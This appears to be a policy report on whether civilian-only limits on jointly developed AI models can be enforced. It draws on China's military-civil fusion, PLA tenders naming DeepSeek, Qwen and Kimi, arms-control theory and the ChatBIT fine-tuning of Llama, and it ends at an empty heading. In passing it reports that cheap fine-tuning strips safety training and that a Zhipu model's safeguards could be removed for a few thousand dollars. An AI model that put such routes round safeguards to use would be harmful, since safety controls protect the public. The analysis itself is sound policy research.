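# Military-civil fusion and whether civilian-only limits on shared AI models can be enforced

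## What a civilian-only limit on a shared AI model would have to control

A civilian-only limit on an artificial intelligence (AI) model bars armed forces, and anyone working for them, from using it. Some proposals for joint projects, in which several states would fund, build and share the most capable models, reserve those models for civilian purposes. The models are dual-use, meaning the same system can serve civilian and military work.

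Suppose a joint project gives its member states a model that reads documents, writes software and plans deliveries. One member's health ministry uses it to keep hospitals stocked, and then the same state's defence ministry wants to use it to keep artillery units stocked. China's standing policy of military-civil fusion aims to join its civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology, but a defence ministry in any country would have reasons to make this request. The project's rules forbid military use. The effect of that ban depends on what the member already holds and on what the other members can find out and do.

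### What a member state would hold

A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, used to turn a user's question into an answer. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the model predicts its examples well. Separate software uses the weights to calculate each answer. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, note that anyone who has the weights can usually rebuild that software without much trouble, so a supplier has to guard the weights.

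In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights. With hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's computers and the user sees only its outputs, through a chat window or a programming interface. The difference matters most once something has gone wrong, because a host can monitor its customers, close an account, or change the model for everybody at once, while nobody can recall released weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert assessment, points out that websites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but that a motivated user can still get a copy somebody else has kept. In 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to unofficial sites carrying its Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests.

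A joint project could also give the weights only to member governments. In terms of control, this is much closer to open release than to hosting. The project would know at first which ministries had copies, but it could not cut off their use of the model later.

A user with the weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples to suit it to a particular job. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning as a service, and Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar's worth of it removed the safety training from a version of ChatGPT. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, requires only hosted access.

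### Licence, contract, treaty clause and technical lock

A civilian-only limit can take four forms. A licence gives permission to use the model on conditions that apply to every copy. A contract is a promise by a named customer. A treaty clause is a promise by one state to others. A technical lock is a feature of the model, or of the machines that run it, that makes the forbidden use fail. Commercial developers usually list forbidden uses in an acceptable use policy that is part of their licence or contract.

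Licences appear to be the strongest control because they are written to bind anyone who obtains the model, but they normally rest on copyright, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers model weights. An automated process produces the weights, so they may lack the human author that US copyright law requires. Even with a human author, they are probably functional objects, which copyright does not protect. A contract does not depend on copyright, but it binds only the people who made it, not someone else who picks up the outputs or a stray copy of the model. Some American courts also will not enforce a contract term that forbids copying material that copyright does not protect.

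This analysis covers American law and private companies. States could fill the gap by legislating, and Henderson and Lemley recommend that statutes, not company terms, separate good uses of AI from bad ones. A treaty clause has the further advantage of binding the government whose defence ministry is asking for access, but the other members must still discover any breach and respond.

A technical lock would spare them both tasks, but it remains largely an aspiration for models whose weights have been shared outside the developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning as a research goal.

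### The argument that such a limit cannot hold

The case against civilian-only limits runs as follows.

1. The same abilities serve civilian and military work.
2. Members receive the model's weights, or at least its outputs.
3. Adapting the model to military work is cheap, and outsiders can hardly see it.
4. The supplier has little to punish a breach with.
5. A member that wants to use the model for its armed forces can therefore do so, and the limit restrains only those who would have kept to it anyway.

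Civilian and military tasks can require the same abilities. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper written at OpenAI, pairs medical diagnosis with battlefield triage, customer support with intelligence analysis, and commercial logistics with military supply. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further, arguing that military and civilian AI are identical technologies in different settings, so restricting one while permitting the other is "structurally impossible".

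A rule can restrict where a technology is used and who uses it, even when it cannot restrict what the technology can do. Britain taxes diesel for tractors less than diesel for cars. The fuel is the same, but the rule works tolerably well because the lower-taxed diesel contains a red dye that inspectors can check for in a car's tank. AI models have no equivalent marker, so the problem is detecting military use.

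There is fairly strong evidence on what it takes to adapt a general model to defence use. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems adapted Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team gathered 8,119 public documents, mostly US military doctrine and manuals, and filtered them down to about 107 million tokens (word fragments, so perhaps 80 million words). Other language models then turned a sample of this material and ten years of defence news into 255,000 questions with answers. The team trained Qwen on the documents, then on the questions and answers, and finally on some 19,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They mixed in general examples at each stage to preserve its ordinary skills. The model improved on defence questions and stayed competitive on general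 ones.

*EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a similar adaptation of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, using 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The adapted model matched or beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 in all but two settings on four military test sets, which covered combat arms, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. The adapted model can run on a device with no network connection. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025), a French competition entry, reports that adapting the open-weight model Mistral-7B improved its defence knowledge without reducing its general ability.

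These tests mostly measure what a model knows, using questions the developers assembled. They don't establish how much the models would help in an operation. They do show that a ministry with a copy of the weights could adapt a civilian model for military staff work using public documents and ordinary methods, without the original developer's help or knowledge. Outsiders know about these models because their makers published papers.

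The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes identifying patterns that developers can place in a model's weights to help trace it, and methods for inferring whether one model descends from another. Making the patterns survive modification is still an open problem. An inspector would also need access to the suspect model, which a defence ministry might keep on a network with no connection to the internet.

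A host can punish misuse by banning the user, as OpenAI did in January 2024 to a developer who had built an imitation of the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A supplier of open weights can only look for misuse and sue. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms by the end of 2024, despite clear evidence of misuse.

A ministry banned from using the joint project's model could also switch to an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the lag at only several months. How much the ban would hurt the ministry depends on how much a few months matter to it, and they may matter a good deal when progress is fast.

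The argument also mixes facts about the technology with choices the project makes. No rule can make planning hospital deliveries take different skills from planning ammunition deliveries. But the project decides whether to give members the model's weights or hosted access, and whether to hold back anything members will want next year.

### Why inspection can cost more than it is worth

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) try to explain why states manage to limit some dual-use technologies but not others. An arms control agreement has to give each side enough information to detect cheating, without inspections disclosing secrets that would leave the inspected side vulnerable. In their theory, two properties of a technology determine how hard it is to do both.

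Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military version has its own development path, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can be converted to military use. Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look closely, and if integration is also high, they will see a great deal besides what they came to check.

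| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Limits possible with little or restricted inspection: warships, aircraft |
| Military use hard to tell apart | Limits possible with close inspection: production of nuclear material | "Dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe checked this against 24 armament technologies, some of which changed category over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets were launched from well-known centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and limits on missiles followed.

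A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. During talks in the late 1970s on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove the Shuttle harmless. By then, satellites were widely used for both military and commercial purposes. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that the information revealed by inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

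Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Signs of military purpose would be inside the software, and a state that opened its software to inspectors might expose many other military and commercial systems. They suggest that states monitor behaviour instead of capabilities, though they accept that states will then be able to respond only after the damage is done. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an essay against racing to build superintelligence, applies the same theory and also concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

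This finding may not carry over to a joint project, for two reasons. First, the study left out technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, yet its conclusion describes AI as an enabling technology, so its verdict on AI extends the theory beyond the cases that tested it. Vaynman and Volpe say that including such technologies would have made their results look stronger, since no agreement limits them, but they concede that states had little reason to want such limits. Second, most of the agreements they studied were between rivals, whereas members of a joint project already share the model, so an inspector would learn nothing by seeing it. Inspection would instead risk exposing the military data and systems that a member had connected to the model.

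### How the theory applies to general-purpose models

Hickey applies this theory to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular jobs, and argues that distinguishability changes as a model moves from inputs to use. Among the inputs, data and algorithms reveal almost nothing about purpose. Computing hardware is easier to track, since a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but an observer who finds a large computing centre still cannot tell what it is for. Fine-tuning data reveals more because it is narrow. A collection of labelled missile launchers, for example, has few civilian uses. But this data is also what a defence ministry would least like to show, the same dilemma that arose in the anti-satellite talks. The weights fit in fairly small files, whose transfer is hard to detect.

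Hickey expects the line between civilian and military AI to fade at the second stage, the model's capabilities, as models become more general. The line sharpens again at the third stage, when somebody builds the model into a system, because military hardware is specialised and other states can watch its testing and deployment. For the fourth stage, deployment, Hickey proposes a ratio. If civilian models improve by *x* per cent and military capabilities rise by *y* per cent as a result, then *y/x* measures how readily civilian progress turns into military strength. A value near 1 means the two are hard to tell apart.

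In July 2024 Hickey judged the ratio low because models were too unreliable for many military settings, and considered it a safeguard that every company at the frontier was American. Both judgements are now dated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models in 2025 that performed comparably to leading closed ones, and the defence adaptations described above came after those releases.

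Hickey's practical advice, that limits on weapons platforms are more workable than limits on models, has held up better. Hickey admits, though, that an inspector could hardly confirm which model a weapon was running, because software is so easy to change. For a joint project, this suggests a narrower rule that bans only putting the shared model into weapons. This would be easier to check than a ban on all military use. It would also allow the planning, intelligence and supply work that a defence ministry is likely to want first.

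### Four conditions for an enforceable limit

The four conditions below draw on these works, though none presents them as a list. This report compiled them to compare the cases that follow. A limit has to meet all four to stop a member determined to break it. A limit that meets fewer may still restrain a government whose own courts, auditors or newspapers take the rule seriously.

1. The forbidden use can be defined. A ban on use by armed forces and their contractors is clear enough at the centre. It is less clear for a military hospital, or for a university laboratory with a defence grant. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that the line is blurring as armed forces come to rely on public cloud computing, models and researchers. It recommends that institutions keep civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure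 and funding apart, which would give a rule something to attach to.

2. A breach can be seen, at a price in disclosed secrets that the members will accept. Hosted access helps, because the supplier can keep records of use, although a civilian agency could still pass outputs to the army. Once a member runs its own copy, the others depend on inspection, intelligence or leaks.

3. The supplier can withhold something the user still needs. That might be the hosted model itself, computing power, technical support or the next version. A ministry with a working copy of the weights needs none of these today, and its dependence grows only as the copy falls behind newer models.

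4. The supplier is willing to withhold it. Henderson and Lemley observe that the big AI companies can easily afford lawyers, and they put the lack of lawsuits down mainly to a doubtful legal case. A joint project would have a more awkward reason to hesitate. The member in breach would also be one of its funders, with a vote on the penalty and perhaps with computing centres that the others rely on.

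## China's military-civil fusion and the army's purchase of civilian models

Military-civil fusion encourages China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to get technology from civilian companies and universities. If China took part in a joint project, those same companies and universities could use the shared models. The evidence of what an army wants from civilian models is also unusually good in China, because PLA units advertise for some of what they buy, and a number of the advertisements name the model.

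### How the policy developed

Military-civil fusion developed from a strategy that worked in nearly the opposite direction. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration, which encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods, both to help the civilian economy and to make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). Officials under Hu studied how other countries, including the United States, combined their military and civilian strengths.

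Under Xi Jinping, military-civil fusion became a central part of defence planning. In November 2013 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for guiding the better private companies into military research, production and maintenance. Procurement reforms followed. In January 2017 the Party leadership set up a central commission, headed by Xi, to direct the policy.

For a software company, the policy works mainly through procurement. State-owned enterprises used to win the vast majority of military contracts, and other firms faced barriers they often could not overcome. The reforms aim to lower those barriers so that more civilian firms bid. A firm that does well on a small public contract may get access to work that the PLA does not advertise. McFaul and colleagues add that such work can pay better than civilian sales, where competition cuts into profits, and that registered military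 suppliers can get government subsidies.

### What Chinese law requires of companies

Many firms therefore work for the PLA by choice, but the law can also compel them. Under Article 7 of the National Defence Law, enterprises, public institutions and other organisations "shall support and participate" in national defence development. Article 11 makes an organisation legally liable if it unlawfully refuses to meet its defence obligations. The official English text, China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), adds the words "in accordance with the law" to Article 7, so other statutes and orders determine what a particular company must do. Article 56 covers help with training, readiness and operations other than war, so the duty to assist also applies outside emergencies.

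Other security laws let more officials ask organisations for help. According to the China Justice Observer's summary, Article 77 of the 2015 National Security Law obliges organisations to give necessary support to "relevant military organs". Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires any organisation to support and assist state intelligence work. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies, which include military ones, demand that help. Du and Yu (2020) also describe this power.

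Article 51 of the National Defence Law also allows the state to expropriate or requisition equipment, vehicles, premises and other property for mobilisation, with compensation for direct losses. Thorne (2024) testified to a US congressional commission that, in a requisition, the military drafts a request, the government coordinates among its offices and sends an order to the owner, and the authorities pay compensation if the property comes back damaged or the owner suffers other direct losses. With some exceptions, the procedure covers any public or private resource.

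China later revised its National Defence Mobilisation Law for the first time since 2010, and the new version took effect on 1 October 2026. It defines mobilisation as including measures to "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities", and commits the state to using advanced technologies in mobilisation, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War, in its *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, judged that Beijing could now mobilise civilian AI companies short of war. It also presented the power to expropriate property as new, which is doubtful because Article 51 of the older defence law already provided for expropriation. Article 47 of that law also set a low threshold for mobilisation, allowing it when the country's "development interests" came under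 threat.

Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* (2026) examines the draft law that China's legislature published in April. Duties to stockpile goods and supply them on a priority basis would also cover data and software, and the draft promotes technical standards common to civilian and military systems. Hoffman concludes that a commercial model such as Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is legally a "mobilizable asset", and that companies must constantly prepare for conversion to military use.

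These powers matter little for open-weight models, which a PLA unit can download without compelling anyone. They would matter much more for a model that its developer kept on its own computers, or one that a joint project had entrusted to a Chinese company for civilian use. Requisition also burdens the owner of a model less than the owner of a truck, because the army can copy the weights and leave the original. But if the army requisitioned a model from a company that had promised foreign partners to keep the army out, the company would have to break either its contract or Chinese law.

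Other governments have such powers too. The American Defense Production Act, for instance, lets the president put defence orders ahead of civilian ones. A contract between a joint project and a company would be a weak barrier in any country whose government can override it.

### Who supplies AI to the PLA

The fullest public evidence on the PLA's AI suppliers comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. McFaul and colleagues at CSET collected 2,857 notices from January 2023 to December 2024 in which the PLA announced the winner of an AI-related contract. They found the notices with keyword searches, used language models to sort them and extract names and prices, and checked a sample by hand. They defined AI broadly, including virtual reality, logistics systems and smart manufacturing as well as language models and drones.

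These notices listed 3,789 organisations as bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. The study focused on the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations where it could identify them. Of these, 243 (72%) were companies that did not declare any state ownership, which CSET calls nontraditional vendors. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions.

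The older state firms still lead by most other measures. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector. China Electronics Technology Group, a state conglomerate that makes military radars, won 90 contracts. In the notices that listed prices, state-owned enterprises won $242.9 million in contracts, against $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors. The state-owned enterprises' average contract was worth about $747,000, more than four times the nontraditional vendors' average of $170,000.

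"Nontraditional" vendors can also have ties to the state. The vendor with the most contracts, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its ultimate owners after the sale. Sichuan Tengden, another of these vendors, sold a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, one of the first known times a company outside the state sector supplied a complete weapons system. Its founder had been a senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in it.

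Civilian universities also won contracts. Tsinghua University won seven and Shanghai Jiao Tong University fifteen. East China Normal University won five, including one for software that models the surroundings of unmanned vehicles for navigation. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which rates Chinese universities by their links to the military, had put East China Normal in its low-risk group.

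The dataset probably undercounts what the PLA buys, because it has no classified contracts and is missing some notices from early 2023. Outsiders can't tell whether the missing purchases follow the same pattern as the public ones. The 2,090 notices with prices total $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. The number of public notices rose by a fifth, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

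### Disagreement over how well the policy works

McFaul and colleagues find it unclear whether military-civil fusion is responsible for the rise of the new suppliers, and they describe the procurement reforms of the past decade as a mixed success. Two thirds of the new vendors were founded after 2010, including 73 between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was promoting the policy. But China's whole technology sector was growing quickly then. A company might have started selling to the PLA because officials had made it easier, or because it had a good product and the army had money. The dataset begins in 2023, so it can't show how suppliers' shares changed when the reforms came in.

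There is some evidence of real competition. Vendors without declared state ownership won 61 per cent of the contracts they appear to have bid for, compared with 63 per cent for state-owned enterprises. This comparison is rough because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids. State firms also remain sheltered from competition in major weapons systems, where the largest sums are at stake.

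*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025), from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives a more confident account. Jamestown found that private companies had won most of the PLA contracts for tools built on DeepSeek's models. It argues that, given military-civil fusion, the army's use of DeepSeek "was only ever a matter of time". But it suggests a commercial reason for the private firms' success, that state enterprises may be more cautious and slower to adapt. An army without a fusion policy might therefore have bought the same tools from the same firms.

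Chinese officials now use the term military-civil fusion less in public. McFaul and colleagues call the reasons unclear and consider the goals unchanged. Hoffman describes the same merging of development and defence under a newer label, the "Integrated National Strategic System and Capabilities". Officials may be avoiding the old name because it caused problems abroad. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to some Chinese students and researchers because of ties to institutions that support the policy. The mobilisation law is better evidence of the government's intentions than how often officials use the term, because the law explicitly aims to convert civilian strength into military capability.

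The PLA already buys from some of the companies and universities that would be natural users of a joint project's models in China. For a civilian-only limit, this matters more than whether the purchases result from policy or ordinary business.

### DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi in PLA tenders

Award notices show who won a contract. A tender, in which a military unit sets out what it wants to buy, sometimes shows which model the unit has in mind. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, also from CSET, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) searched thousands of PLA tenders from 2023 and 2024 for technology used in command, intelligence and targeting.

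DeepSeek became prominent in the tenders during 2025. Over about six months, Jamestown found dozens of procurement documents with explicit requests for tools based on DeepSeek's models, a small number on a platform that carries about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters, in an article carried by the Taipei Times (2025), counted a dozen PLA tenders naming DeepSeek and one naming Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

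More recent examples appear in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, and in a joint report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, published on 20 November 2026 and described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date of notice | Models named | What the PLA wanted | Account |
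|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM (from Zhipu) | Models for a military office network, open to local adaptation | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range for a unit in Anhui Province | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Sixteen Nvidia chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
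| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software development and AI agents on an isolated network | IANS |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range | IANS |

McFaul and Bresnick also describe two tenders without giving dates. In one, a PLA buyer wanted a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. In the other, the buyer wanted a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack".

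A cyber range is a training environment for practising attacks on computer systems and their defence. Both cyber-range notices listed "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" as requirements. They were issued about sixteen months apart if the July notice is from 2026, as the order of IANS's account implies. They may still concern a single project, since a buyer can advertise again for a later phase or after a failed tender. Neither account links the two notices, so they are evidence of at least one such project and possibly two.

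The models available for this work have also become more capable. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, one of the two committees behind the November report, an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself. The developer rated it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees estimated that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

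None of these tenders proves that a unit received or used the system. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Other evidence suggests that some use has begun. Jamestown reports that trials are under way and cites an engineer at a state aircraft design institute who told Chinese media that their team was using DeepSeek in its research. Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyses security threats, judged that PLA intelligence work very likely uses both Chinese and foreign models, including some from Meta and OpenAI. Jamestown still called adoption "nascent" in October 2025.

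Some specialists inside the PLA have doubts. Experts at an army academy wrote that R1, DeepSeek's large reasoning model, was too big for small autonomous vehicles. They described V3 as more compact and better suited to such machines but weaker at reasoning, and reported that it sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other Chinese analysts worried that openly available code would expose military systems to manipulation or leaks. These objections concern reliability and security, and the army's right to use civilian models does not seem to be in dispute.

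According to an annex to the House report, people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. This is weaker evidence than the tenders because outsiders can't check it, and meetings alone do not show that Zhipu gave the bureau anything.

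Most of this evidence comes from people with a policy to promote. McFaul and Bresnick argue for limiting China's access to American chips. The House report is mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models. It compares these models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The committees' Republican chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. This gives them a reason to choose the most alarming tenders, so their selection is a poor guide to what the PLA usually wants from a language model. The tenders themselves are more trustworthy, since the PLA wrote them for its own suppliers.

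### What a civilian-only promise by China would mean

Suppose China joined a project whose treaty barred military use, and its science ministry received the weights of a shared model. The ministry would want to give copies to the country's best laboratories and companies, some of which would already be working for the PLA.

The treaty would first have to define which users it forbids. If it barred every organisation with a military contract, it would exclude Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong and East China Normal University, along with many of the 1,560 contract winners in the CSET study. China would probably refuse to join on those terms. If the treaty admitted these organisations for civilian work only, each would have to keep its civilian and military projects separate. This separation would conflict with military-civil fusion and with the common technical standards in the draft mobilisation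 law.

The July tender for medical records raises a different problem. A military hospital that uses a model to write up patients' notes is part of the armed forces, so the simplest version of the rule would forbid this use. Few other members would object to it. But if they made an exception for hospitals, the PLA would legally hold a copy of the model, and one person with a storage drive might be able to move it to another office.

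The treaty would have at least some support in Chinese law. Article 70 of the National Defence Law commits China to observe the agreements it has made in its military relations with other countries, so a government that wanted to keep its promise could cite the law when telling the PLA not to use the shared model. The other members could not force the government to do this, and the same leadership directs both the ministry that receives the model and the armed forces that might want it.

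China might keep the promise simply because it would lose little by doing so. The PLA already has several capable Chinese models to choose from, and many of its tenders require domestic technology. Jamestown describes enthusiasm for "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning control over one's own AI, and fears about the security of open-source systems. Officers with those views would hesitate to build a command system on a model if foreigners had helped to train it and knew its weaknesses.

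The PLA's requests for chips suggest that this preference has limits. Despite the push for Chinese hardware, a PLA laboratory asked in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which were under American export controls, for research using DeepSeek and Qwen. In July 2025 another notice requested a server with Nvidia H20 chips. Some units evidently want the foreign product when it is better. They would likewise be more tempted to use a shared model the larger its lead over Chinese ones, and a joint project to build the world's most capable models would aim to create such a lead.

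The project would have little to withhold if China broke the rule. The May 2026 notice required four Chinese model families to run on an internal military network without internet access, so the buyer would not depend heavily on any one supplier. Users can also have little connection to a model's developer, as the House inquiry into American companies showed. Airbnb ran customised Qwen models on computers in the United States, and both Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one.

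Even if the promise were fully kept, the PLA could benefit indirectly from the shared model. Chinese engineers who worked with the model would learn from it, and their companies might use what they learned, or the model's outputs, to improve their own products, which the PLA could then buy. McFaul and Bresnick expect the army to benefit from progress in China's civilian AI sector generally, through contracts and through open models such as DeepSeek's. A ban on military use of one model would not prevent such indirect benefits. To prevent them, a project would also have to keep the model from Chinese civilian companies, which would defeat the purpose of sharing it.

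### What outsiders can learn from public notices

Detection looks more promising at first. Researchers in Washington learned from procurement notices that PLA units wanted DeepSeek for a cyber range, Qwen for a command system and Kimi for an isolated network. The problem Vaynman and Volpe describe, that inspections can expose too many secrets, doesn't arise when the buyer publishes the information itself.

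The PLA has a practical reason to publish notices of its AI purchases. It wants more companies to compete for its contracts, and small software firms cannot bid on work they don't know about. If the army hid every AI purchase, it would have to rely on suppliers it already knew and would lose some of the competition that the procurement reforms were meant to create. Because military-civil fusion gives the PLA this reason to publish, it makes the army's purchasing easier for outsiders to monitor.

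A foreign ban does not necessarily lead the PLA to hide its purchases either. The laboratory that wanted H100 chips advertised for them although the United States restricted their export. In July 2024 another PLA unit sought computing time from a supplier able to provide controlled Nvidia chips. But China had never accepted those American controls, so the notices embarrassed the chips' sellers more than the Chinese government. The tenders for Chinese models also broke no promise to another state. A notice that named a joint project's model, however, would be written evidence that China had violated a treaty, so procurement officers would have a much stronger motive to leave the name out.

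They could do so without changing their habits much. The contract titles in the CSET study already include a control system "for a Certain Type of UAV" and a project to design and verify "a Certain Model Algorithm". A unit could advertise for an engineer to install "a large language model" and tell the winning bidder which one after signing the contract. It could also invite a few trusted firms privately, or classify the whole purchase. A unit that obtained the shared weights from a civilian ministry would not need to buy the model, and might advertise only for servers.

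The House inquiry gives some idea of how hard the search would then become. Over seven months the two committees obtained documents and briefings from American companies and held classified briefings, but still found much of the American economy's use of Chinese models hard to track. They point out that somebody can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product. The committees were looking at companies in their own country that answered their letters, and foreign inspectors looking for a renamed model on a PLA network could not count on such answers.

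Public notices would therefore reveal a careless breach, or one that a local unit committed without approval from above. That has some value, because the Chinese government might rather stop a small unauthorised use than defend it to the other members. If the leadership itself had decided to use the model, it could keep the notices secret. Fewer companies would then bid, but installing a model the state already held would not require many bidders.

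## ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot built on a model whose licence forbade it

Before DeepSeek's models became popular with the PLA, some Chinese military researchers were working with Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the researchers fine-tuned Llama into a chatbot called ChatBIT and published a paper about it, so outsiders know who broke the rule, how they did it and how Meta responded.

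### The paper of June 2024

In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (2024), Zhang, Li and colleagues describe a chatbot for open-source intelligence, which analysts compile from public material such as news sites. They considered ordinary language models unsuitable because these models too often present false information as fact. They therefore fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 military dialogue records that they had collected online.

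Three of the six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University of China. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The authors acknowledged a grant from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, which is not a military fund. A joint project that gave its model to a Chinese university for civilian research could easily end up supporting a team like this one.

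The researchers tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B, another chatbot derived from Llama. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four BLEU and ROUGE measures, which count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes two examples from the ChatBIT paper. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese measure of how much a weapon adds to combat power.

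The paper became widely known outside China on 1 November 2024, when Cheung's analysis appeared and Reuters published Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*. According to Reuters, the researchers intended ChatBIT for intelligence analysis and hoped to explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions once they had refined it. They did not disclose whether anyone was using it. China's defence ministry and the researchers did not reply to Reuters' questions.

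### Which Llama it was, and what "90 per cent" meant

Pomfret and Pang identified the base model as "Llama 2 13B" and dated its release to February 2023, but that was when the first generation of Llama came out. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) gives Llama 2's release date as 18 July 2023. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta’s Llama* (2024), a later version of the Reuters story, drops the date but keeps "Llama 2". RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from Singapore, repeats that name.

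Cheung also describes the base as Llama 2, but cites Meta's February 2023 paper on the first generation and gives that generation's figure of one trillion training tokens. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues call the model "LLaMA-13B", using Meta's capitalisation for the first generation. The comparison with Vicuna doesn't show which generation they used, because LMSYS built early versions of Vicuna on the first Llama and a later one on Llama 2. The first generation is the more likely base, but this is not certain. The terms of both generations forbade military use.

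The reported comparison with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, does not show that ChatBIT came close to it. Reuters reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were "roughly 90%" as capable as GPT-4. That figure almost certainly comes from LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which announced the Vicuna model and put its quality at more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's, not GPT-4's. GPT-4 graded the answers, in what LMSYS called a "fun and non-scientific evaluation". ChatBIT later beat Vicuna by a few points on a different test.

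### What the licence forbade and how Meta replied

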